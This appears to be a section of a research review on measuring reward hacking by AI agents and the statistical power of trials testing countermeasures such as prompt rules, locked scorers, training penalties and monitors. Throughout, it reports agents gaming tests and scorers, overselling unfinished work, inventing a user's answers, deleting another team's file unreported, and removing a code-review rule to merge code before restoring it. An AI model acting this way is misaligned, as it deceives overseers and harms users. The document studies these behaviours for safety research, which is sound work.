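Importance sampling can estimate the rate of an event that is too rare to observe directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

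These were single answers to single questions. In a long episode, the weight is a product over every token the model writes, and Desai and colleagues' agents wrote an average of about 148,000 tokens per episode. Even if the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by only 1%, in random directions, the weights of typical episodes will differ by a factor of around 50. A few episodes will then dominate the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that extreme weights can make such an estimate collapse, even when the altered model often produces the event. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many developers do not provide.

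*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a bad answer, fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extended it to predict the worst case among many more prompts. When 900 prompts were used to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger is worth worrying about, but it is too coarse to detect a halving of the risk. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

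A simpler option is to count a precursor, an event that often leads to a hack and is more common than hacks are. Suppose an agent opens the scorer's folder in 40% of episodes and hacks in a quarter of those, for a hack rate of 10%. If a countermeasure halves how often the agent opens the folder, researchers need about 80 episodes per arm to detect the drop, compared with 430 to detect a halving of the hack rate.

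A fall in how often the agent opens the folder indicates a fall in hacking only if the agent still hacks in a quarter of the episodes in which it opens the folder. If that share rises to a half, the hack rate is still 10%. If the share stays at a quarter, 80 episodes per arm would yield about 8 hacks in 32 such episodes without the countermeasure and 4 in 16 with it, too few to tell whether the share has changed. In Desai and colleagues' benchmark, the proportion of attempted hacks that agents went on to ship, which is a similar share, varied widely between models. A fall in a precursor is therefore a good reason to pay for a larger study, but researchers still need to count hacks.

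## Controlled trials of countermeasures: what they found and how precisely

Controlled trials run an agent with and without a countermeasure and compare the results. The trials differ greatly in size, so interpreting each result requires knowing the trial's minimum detectable effect, the smallest reduction that a study of its size would detect 80% of the time. A trial that finds no significant change is good evidence only against reductions larger than this minimum.

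### A rule against shortcuts in BAITBENCH

Prasad and colleagues tested whether a rule in the prompt would stop agents from taking shortcuts in small machine-learning problems. Each problem uses a table with 50 numeric columns and between 100 and 100,000 rows. In two of the three kinds of problem, the public test data overlap with the training data, so an agent can look up answers instead of predicting them. In the third, the labels are coin flips, and an agent can score well above 50% only by fitting the public test set. The shortcuts fail on a second test set that the agent never sees.

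Seven agents each attempted 90 of these problems with an ordinary prompt and the same 90 with a validity rule. The rule was that a better score did not count if it appeared to depend on leakage, duplicated rows or similar flaws.

Across 1,258 episodes, the rule reduced the hack rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, a drop of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5).

| Agent | Reduction with the rule | 95% interval |
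|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 points | 15.6 to 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9 points | 2.8 to 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 points | 0.0 to 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 points | 0.6 to 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0 points | −2.2 to 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 points | −5.7 to 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −8.3 points | −17.2 to 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of the average reduction. The average reduction among the other six agents is about 3 points. The intervals imply a minimum detectable effect of 7 to 13 points for a single agent, so the trial could easily have missed a 6-point reduction in any one of them.

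Using the same datasets in both arms made the pooled result more precise. About 630 independent episodes per arm would have given a minimum detectable effect of 8 points, but the reported interval implies a minimum of about 5 points.

The rule also changed what agents wrote about their shortcuts. The agent hacked under both prompts in 282 pairs of episodes, 238 of which had usable labels. In those 238 pairs, the agent called its method invalid or questionable in 9.7% of episodes without the rule and 26.5% with it. These admissions may have made hacks easier for the judges to recognise in the arm with the rule. If so, the true reduction is somewhat larger than 6.2 points.

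### Where the judges disagreed

Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled every episode. They agreed on 93.6% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.87, and their agreement was about the same in both arms. A third judge, from a model family that was not being tested in the trial, labelled 59.5% of all episodes as hacks, compared with an average of 57.1% for the first two.

The two judges agreed less on the coin-flip task, where kappa was 0.52. Claude labelled 11.7% of those episodes as hacks and GPT-5.4 labelled 21.0%. An honest model can score a little above 50% by luck, and the judges differed on when to attribute a score to luck and when to overfitting. Of the three tasks, this one had the lowest hack rate and the least reliable labels.

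People labelled only 31 episodes, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 usable cases. Agreement on ordinary episodes is probably higher, but this sample can't provide the error rates needed for a Rogan–Gladen correction.

### A pilot result that did not reproduce

Before building BAITBENCH, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 train a small language model to do better on a mathematics test, in episodes that could last up to five hours. They removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating from the prompt, and the agent cheated in two of three episodes. When they asked it to log its experiments and results, it cheated in none of three.

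If the logging instruction had no effect, both cheating episodes would still occur in the arm without it one time in five. The Fisher's exact p-value is 0.40. A pilot this small can suggest an idea to test but provides almost no evidence that the idea works.

In BAITBENCH, every agent was told to log its experiments, and most agents cheated in more than half of their episodes. The researchers then asked four agents to also judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among episodes with at least one logged experiment, the hack rate was 55.6% without this request and 56.3% with it.

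The follow-up changed the tasks and tested reflection on top of logging, so it was not an exact repeat. It also had only 71 episodes per arm, so it could have missed a reduction of 15 points.

### METR's anti-cheating prompts

METR tested whether different instructions would stop o3 from reward hacking when asked to make a program run faster, with 20 attempts per instruction. Asking it to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible effect". When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts (95% interval 48% to 85%).

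These tests are good evidence that the instructions did not come close to eliminating hacking, but weak evidence that they had no effect. If o3 planned a hack in 16 of 20 attempts both with and without an instruction, the interval for the change would extend about 25 percentage points in each direction. With samples of this size and a baseline of 80%, the minimum detectable effect is about 40 points.

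METR counted only plans in the model's first reply, so the test can't show whether an instruction made o3 abandon its plan later, or whether an agent that began honestly went on to cheat. OpenAI's systems also flagged some prompts as violations of its usage policy, and METR reran those attempts. If OpenAI flagged hacking attempts more often than honest ones, the reported rates are too low.

### Locking the scorer

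A change to the environment can appear to work perfectly because it makes the measured hack impossible. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested agents on three machine-learning tasks where the agent could edit files that included the scoring program. In each episode, the agent proposed changes to the code, and the system applied them and ran the training and scoring programs.

When the files were unprotected, agents tampered with the scorer in half of the 240 episodes for each of two models. When the researchers calculated the score from a clean copy outside the agent's workspace, successful tampering fell to zero, a reduction of 50 percentage points (interval 44 to 56, if the episodes are independent). But changes to the agent's own copy could not affect this score, so the result would have been zero however often the agent tried.

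It is unclear whether the agents also tried less often. The abstract reports that locking eliminated attempts, but the results section gives an attempt rate of 50% and describes the fall as one in compromised scores.

The rate of exactly 50% for both models is also suspicious. Half the episodes used one version of the agent and half used another, so perhaps one version always edited the scorer and the other never did. If so, the 240 episodes contain far less information than 240 independent episodes would.

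The models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both much weaker than current agents. Locking the scorer is still worthwhile for a developer who needs trustworthy scores, although it increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. Scripted attacks confirmed that it closed only one route, since they still succeeded every time when the test data was readable during training.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation in training

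The programming problems in *Steering RL Training* had a loophole that let the small model being trained, Qwen3-4B, write its own version of the function that ran the tests. Every episode was a single answer of at most 1,536 tokens.

The researchers tested each trained model ten times on 113 problems. Models trained without a countermeasure hacked 79% of the time. When a monitor with perfect labels penalised every hack, the rate was close to zero. With screening, which removes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the rate was 0.9%.

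Less accurate monitors gave less consistent results. When the monitor was a language model, hacking still became dominant despite screening in two of three training runs. Penalties worked better than screening overall but harmed the model's coding more when the monitor was often wrong.

Even with a monitor that caught 90% of hacks, training still favoured hacking over failing honestly. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, so hacks averaged 0.8 points. Most honest answers that failed the tests earned 0.5. A larger penalty could bring the average for hacks below that, but it would also punish honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

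The third countermeasure, inoculation prompting, tells the model to exploit the loophole during training, then removes that instruction for testing. This is meant to make the model link hacking to the instruction and stop hacking without it. Some of the resulting models rarely hacked, but others had learned the behaviour almost completely. Khalifa and colleagues had better results on arithmetic puzzles, where the same method nearly eliminated hacking.

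### Ten training runs instead of three

Some of the same researchers trained more models, ten in each condition, in a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). On the programming problems, they measured the share of training runs in which hacks outnumbered correct answers or the model's performance collapsed.

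In the first study, a penalty based on a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) prevented hacking in all three runs. In the follow-up, hacking took over in most runs with a probe penalty. These results are compatible, because zero out of three is consistent with a true share of runs with hacking as high as 71%. The follow-up also used twice as many training steps, and its standard probe was trained on different kinds of tasks. A probe trained on the same programming problems did suppress hacking.

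Even ten runs per condition leave a lot of uncertainty. Hacking took over in all ten unmonitored runs on hard problems and in six of ten on easier ones, a difference with a Fisher's exact p-value of 0.09. An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 100% only if the true share of runs in which hacking took over dropped to about 42% or lower.

In three runs in the follow-up that used one model judge to penalise the model being trained, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, which weren't used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. Labelling the results with a new model judge after training therefore doesn't guarantee an independent measurement. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem because a program could check each answer for the known exploit.

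The measured effect of a countermeasure can also depend on the test. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compared models that received extra training on their written principles with models that received ordinary chat training instead. On one collection of hackable tasks, the two models with the extra training hacked 26% and 24% of the time, while both chat-trained models hacked 37% of the time. On ImpossibleBench, the models with the extra training hacked at least as often as the chat-trained models.

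### Anthropic's production study

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its main result is that models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. The study is often cited as evidence that countermeasures work, but this result is not about how often models reward hack. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting and penalties based on true labels both reduced the unrelated misbehavior in a large model.

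According to the same account, Anthropic did not investigate whether inoculation prompting reduced the hacking the model had learned. A developer could therefore use the study to argue that inoculation makes hacking less damaging, but not that it makes hacking less frequent. The study provides no effect to compare with the hack rates in the other trials.

### Training trials with agents in 2026

No training-time trial published in 2026 appears to have tested a countermeasure on episodes of thousands of steps. The closest is *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which the Qwen Team trained an agent to repair real software projects. A monitor read the record of every episode and penalised the agent for actions such as looking up the published fix. The developers regularly reviewed new episodes and added any new shortcuts they found to the monitor's list.

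On three benchmarks, the average hack rate was 37.8% without the monitor and 1.3% with it. The share of tasks that the agent solved without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

The reduction is large, but the same monitor was used both to penalize hacks and to label them in the final measurement. If the agent learned to hack in ways the monitor missed, the measured rate would fall more than the true rate. Missed hacks are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. For there to be no real reduction, the monitor would have to miss more than 96% of hacks after training. If it missed three-quarters of them, the true rate would be about 5%, still far below 38%.

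The trial also seems to compare just one training run of each kind and to report no intervals, so the result is convincing only for those two models.

The episodes are longer than a single answer but probably not very long. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the same developer, describes a limit of 300 turns on similar tasks. It also reports that many new kinds of hack appeared late in training, such as reconnecting a project to its online source to download the fix. A trial that stops training early could miss such hacks in both arms.

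Other developers describe countermeasures they used in real training but did not compare them with an untreated arm. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents copied solutions from old build files and parallel folders, which the developers then removed. *IQuest-Q1* describes blocking such actions while the agent worked and telling it so.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training, but there was no untreated run to show how high the rate would have been without countermeasures. The developers ran a smaller comparison with and without the grader that ranks solutions and cancels the reward for confirmed hacks. Audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly used questionable workarounds, including configuration changes aimed at the evaluation. The developers described this difference but gave no hack rates. Episodes also grew much longer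 without the grader, which would complicate any comparison of rates per episode.

### The sample sizes that short tasks allow

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study how cheating spreads between agents working together. The agents attempted ImpossibleBench's contest problems, each of which had one faulty test. Each agent could make at most 20 tool calls, and in most experiments it could see its teammates' earlier submissions.

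Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis in writing. He used simulations based on earlier results to choose the number of agents, usually 84 per condition. A program flagged possible cheating, and models that were not shown the condition checked every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. Vaid then revised the program, and more than 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

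In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when a teammate had cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 18 of 84 did. The reduction is 43 percentage points, with an interval of about 29 to 56 if the agents are independent.

Comparing many arms also showed how much a warning's effect depended on the setting, which one trial of a single warning could easily have missed. When the system had already labelled the teammate's cheat as accepted, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

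The total of 20,111 overstates the amount of independent evidence. It counts agents that worked over several rounds once per round. Nearly half of the total (9,167) comes from one experiment with 12 networks of 256 positions, in which agents could influence their neighbours. For conclusions about networks in general, that experiment's sample size is closer to 12 than to 9,167.

### The trials side by side

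The table gives one main comparison from each trial. The studies do not report the values in the last column, which were calculated for this reference from each study's size or reported interval. Other figures marked † were also calculated here. All the calculations except BAITBENCH's treat episodes or training runs as independent, so clustering would make the true minimum detectable effects larger.

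| Trial and countermeasure | What counts as a hack, and source of labels | Tasks and episode length | Episodes per arm | Training runs per arm | Rate without countermeasure | Reduction (95% interval) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues: rule in prompt | Hack in submitted solution; two model judges | Three kinds of data problem; quick experiments until a time limit | About 630 (90 per agent) | No training | 60.2% | 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5) | 5 points pooled, 7 to 13 per agent |
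| METR: instructions in prompt | Plan to hack; METR's classification | One task; first reply only | 20 | No training | More than half | Nearly negligible | 40 points, from an assumed 80% |
| Atinafu and Cohen: locked scorer | Successful tampering; automatic detectors | Three machine-learning tasks; code edits, then training and scoring | 240 per model | No training | 50% | 50 points (44 to 56)† | 13 points |
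| *Steering RL Training*: penalty with true labels | Answer passes only the model's own tests; program | 113 programming problems; one answer | 1,130 per trained model | 3 | 79% | About 79 points | No effect can reach significance with 3 runs |
| Wong and colleagues: easier problems | Run taken over by hacking; program | Programming problems; one answer | Runs counted instead | 10 | 100% of runs | 40 points (p = 0.09)† | 58 points |
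| *The Verification Horizon*: monitor with penalty | Episode triggers monitor; same monitor as in training | Software repair; many steps | Three benchmarks | Apparently 1 | 37.8% | 36.5 points, no interval | Unknown without repeated runs |
| Vaid: warning from teammate | Submission cheats to pass faulty test; program and model readers | Programming problems; up to 20 tool calls | 84 | No training | 64% | 43 points (29 to 56)† | 21 points |

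Most of these trials started from a high rate of hacking, which makes a reduction much easier to detect. Other training studies also start from high rates. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models hacked 99.9% and 78.9% of the time without a countermeasure.

### Could any of these designs detect a halving of a 2% rate?

Detecting a fall in the hacking rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 independent episodes per arm, even with perfect labels. With 20 attempts per arm, as in METR's test, the most likely result is no hacks in either arm. With 84, as in most of Vaid's experiments, researchers would expect about two hacks without the countermeasure and one with it. Vaid saw no cheating by Claude Opus 5.5 in 84 attempts after a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%.

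A trial with 240 episodes per arm, as in *RewardHackingAgents*, would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the reduction in the hack rate. Pooling all seven agents in BAITBENCH would raise that chance to roughly 25%. BAITBENCH's judges disagreed on 6.4% of episodes, more than three times the hack rate to be measured.

Among the trials with published intervals, Thaman's test of a hardened environment comes closest to being able to detect the halving. Its interval implies more than 3,000 episodes per arm, which would be enough if the episodes were independent, but they were short and came from only 24 kinds of task. The prompt trial in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* had fewer than 90 episodes for each combination of model and prompt.

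Vaid's 20,111 agents would be enough if they all took part in a single comparison, but the result would still apply mainly to a small set of programming problems with at most 20 tool calls. A two-arm trial with 2,300 very long episodes per arm would need 4,600 episodes, about three and a half times as many as Desai and colleagues ran for their entire benchmark.

Large training runs already produce enough episodes to detect a halving of the reward hacking rate. *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 episodes per training step, with 16 attempts at each task. If attempts at the same task have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, one step provides as much information as about 4,600 independent episodes. A developer could therefore detect a halving by comparing one step of training with the countermeasure to one step without it, provided the labels were accurate in both, although this would still compare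 only two training runs.

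## Rates observed in released systems: developers' reports, public trackers and real use

Developers, testing organisations and outside researchers also publish hack rates for models that people already use. These figures cover newer models and more realistic work than most controlled trials, but they lack a comparison group without the countermeasure. They are also reported in different units, so two rates that look comparable may measure different things.

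### The same behaviour under different denominators

Audits of AI agents on cybersecurity challenges have found cheating rates that differ by more than a hundredfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of such challenges. The Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts.

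Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis's 37% is a share of passes, not of attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of 506 attempts, or about 210, and cheated in about 78 of those passes. That is 15% of all attempts, still about fifty times NIST's rate. The rest of the gap could come from the models, their access to the internet or the thoroughness of the audit. CAISI, the NIST centre that searches these logs for cheating, had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but that check can't find cheats the search missed. CAISI also notes that it originally collected the logs for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts differ between benchmarks.

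Some developers have published scores without checking for cheating. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench with no cheating audit.

Two other results from 2026 show why it matters what a rate is a share of. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at software-repair tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Because this is a share of successes, not of all attempts, it can't be used in a sample-size formula for episodes. Rogero also cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. This is a share of all attempts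 and includes failed hacks, but it applies to only one set of tasks.

METR (2026) later detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same program for running agents. Using the same program makes the comparison fairer, although a model whose cheating is easier to detect would also rank higher.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model monitor to label episodes from cybersecurity tests, counting those in which the tested model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. Every tested model tried to cheat in some episodes. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss hacks. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for a label.

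### Gray Swan's tracker

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

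The tracker's definition of reward hacking is broad. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. This would not have counted as reward hacking in many of the trials in the previous section, because the agent did not deceive a scorer.

Faisal also reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants. If each had only one, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, but 1.1% and 4.1% are not. One hack in 5 runs of one scenario and one in 15 runs of another, for example, would give an average of 1.1%. With only 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single hacked run, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.02% to 4.4%. With more variants, GPT-6.2 Astra's score could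 come from more than one hacked run, though probably not many more.

The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 125 independent runs would give. The table therefore assumes 125 runs for every model, with each score rounded to a whole number of runs, and uses Fisher's exact test.

| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 points | 0.21 |
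| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 points | 0.29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 7.2 points | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 points | 0.01 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 points | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 36.8 points | Below 0.0001 |

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hack far more often in these scenarios than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, and chance clearly doesn't explain gaps that large. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be chance.

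The two results with a p-value of 0.01 are weaker evidence than they appear. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so about two pairs would differ this much by chance even if all the models hacked equally often. Also, with five runs per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, 125 runs provide only as much information as 57 independent runs, and neither result would be significant. Gray Swan could get more information from the same data by comparing the two models scenario by scenario.

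### Real coding sessions

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a study of 8,600 sessions between coding agents and their users, taken from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. Rogero cites the study as evidence that agents cheat in real use as well as in tests.

The researchers looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on its own work without permission. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or the agent's conduct was flagrant.

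In one severe case of overselling, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a faulty tool and got only empty replies. It then invented the user's answers and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent removed the rule that required someone to review its code, merged the code and put the rule back.

Neither rate measures the share of episodes that contain a hack. An agent can oversell unfinished work without having hacked anything, or hack a test and admit it. A session may also contain several episodes.

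If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval for overselling would be 1.5% to 2.1%. That interval doesn't account for errors by the judge, Claude Opus 5. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 86 false alarms in 8,600 sessions, more than half of the roughly 155 severe cases. The researchers had a second model argue against every severe verdict, which should have removed many false alarms. They didn't challenge the negative verdicts this way, so the true rate could also be higher.

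The sessions are not independent either. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit code review rules that an agent could break. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to roughly 1%, assuming the user did not also supply a large share of the sessions. Many of the other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%.

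The data can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A developer who compared sessions before and after a new release would have the same problem if users gave the new model harder work.

Public complaints are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many episodes they came from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, of which a language model classified 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking. That 6.0% is a share of complaints and can't be converted to a rate per episode. Changes in the number of complaints can also mislead. If complaints doubled in a year when the number of episodes tripled, complaints per episode would have fallen by a third.

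Even counting incidents can be difficult. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. Someone could count this as one incident or as 1,200 hacked episodes.

### Comparisons in system cards

In its system cards, OpenAI compares each new model with an earlier one, and the new model sometimes does better and sometimes worse. In agentic coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment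 tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. All of these categories include behaviour other than reward hacking.

The simulation is the most informative of these comparisons because its tasks come from real use and both models can be tested on the same ones. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) explains that OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and looks at how it behaves. For coding work, OpenAI simulates the results of tool calls instead of running them on live systems.

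With 54,000 independent tasks per model, a halving in flags is unlikely to be due to chance unless flags are extremely rare. Even a fall from 28 flags (about one task in 1,900) to 14 would be statistically significant.

A more serious possibility is that less of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour was visible to the monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Terminal Wrench tests described earlier, hiding an agent's messages lowered the judges' sensitivity from 62% to 44%. A drop of that size would reduce the number of correct flags by 29% even if the two models misbehaved equally often, which could explain more than half of the reported fall, though not all of it. Two-stage labelling of both models' tasks would show whether the monitor's sensitivity had dropped.

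Readers also need the number of observations behind a rate. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complained that the GPT-6 Astra card did not give the number of test items in an internal benchmark of hallucinations (false statements by the model). Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval for the rate.

### What a change between versions can show about a countermeasure

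Even if the fall in flags is entirely real, it shows that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on these tasks, but not why. Astra may have a different base model, training data and training environments as well as any new countermeasure. To attribute the fall to one countermeasure, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version trained without it. Gray Swan's scores for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 have the same limitation. Both models were tested on the same scenarios, so easier tasks can't explain the improvement, but Anthropic could have changed many things between the two models.

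Greater capability alone could change the hack rate in either direction. A stronger agent finds more exploits, but it can also finish more tasks honestly. Rogero notes that the evidence is mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except in Claude models, while Zhao and colleagues found less hacking overall in more capable models. AISI saw no clear trend. Researchers therefore can't estimate the effect of capability and subtract it from a change in hack rate between versions.

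A new model may also be better at recognising tests. Suppose two models each hack in 5% of ordinary episodes and 5% of the tests they don't recognise, but never when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 60%, the measured rate falls by 56%, from 4.5% to 2%, even though the rate in ordinary use is still 5%.

The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this weakened its own findings. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests. Replaying real tasks should make tests harder to recognise, because the material looks like ordinary work. OpenAI found that models were less likely to recognise such replays as tests.

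Version comparisons are better evidence when a developer predicts a specific change. A countermeasure that targets one exploit, such as downloading published fixes, should make that exploit rarer while unrelated misbehaviour stays about the same. If everything improves, a more general change in the model is a likelier explanation. If the new model hacks as often as the old one on the same tasks, the countermeasure may have prevented some hacks, but it was not enough to make the new model safer than the old one.

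### Planning a trial from observed rates

Observed rates can also help researchers choose the size of a controlled trial. The table applies the earlier formula to several of the rates above, assuming independent observations and perfect labels.

| Observed rate | Unit | Number per arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan) | Run | 36 |
| 14.1% (Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan) | Run | 300 |
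| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, Gray Swan) | Run | 1,100 |
| 1.8% (severe overselling in real use) | Session | 2,600 |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan) | Run | 5,800 |

The last figure is very uncertain. If Astra's score came from one hack in 125 runs, the interval for its true rate is so wide that a trial could need anywhere from about 1,000 to more than 200,000 runs per arm. A trial planned around 5,800 could easily be far too small. A pilot on the trial's own tasks would give a better estimate, provided it ran long enough to find more than one or two hacks.

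Developers already handle enough real work for trials of this size. If the countermeasure is a prompt, they could add it to a random half of sessions, with users' consent, and compare the two halves. Both halves would have the same model and, on average, the same kinds of users and tasks. Randomizing by user would be safer than randomizing by session, because one user's sessions can account for many of the hacks.

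To test a countermeasure used in training, a developer could replay the same past tasks with two models, one trained with the countermeasure and one without. With 54,000 tasks per arm, the study could detect whether a rate as low as 0.09% had halved. It would still need several training runs per arm.
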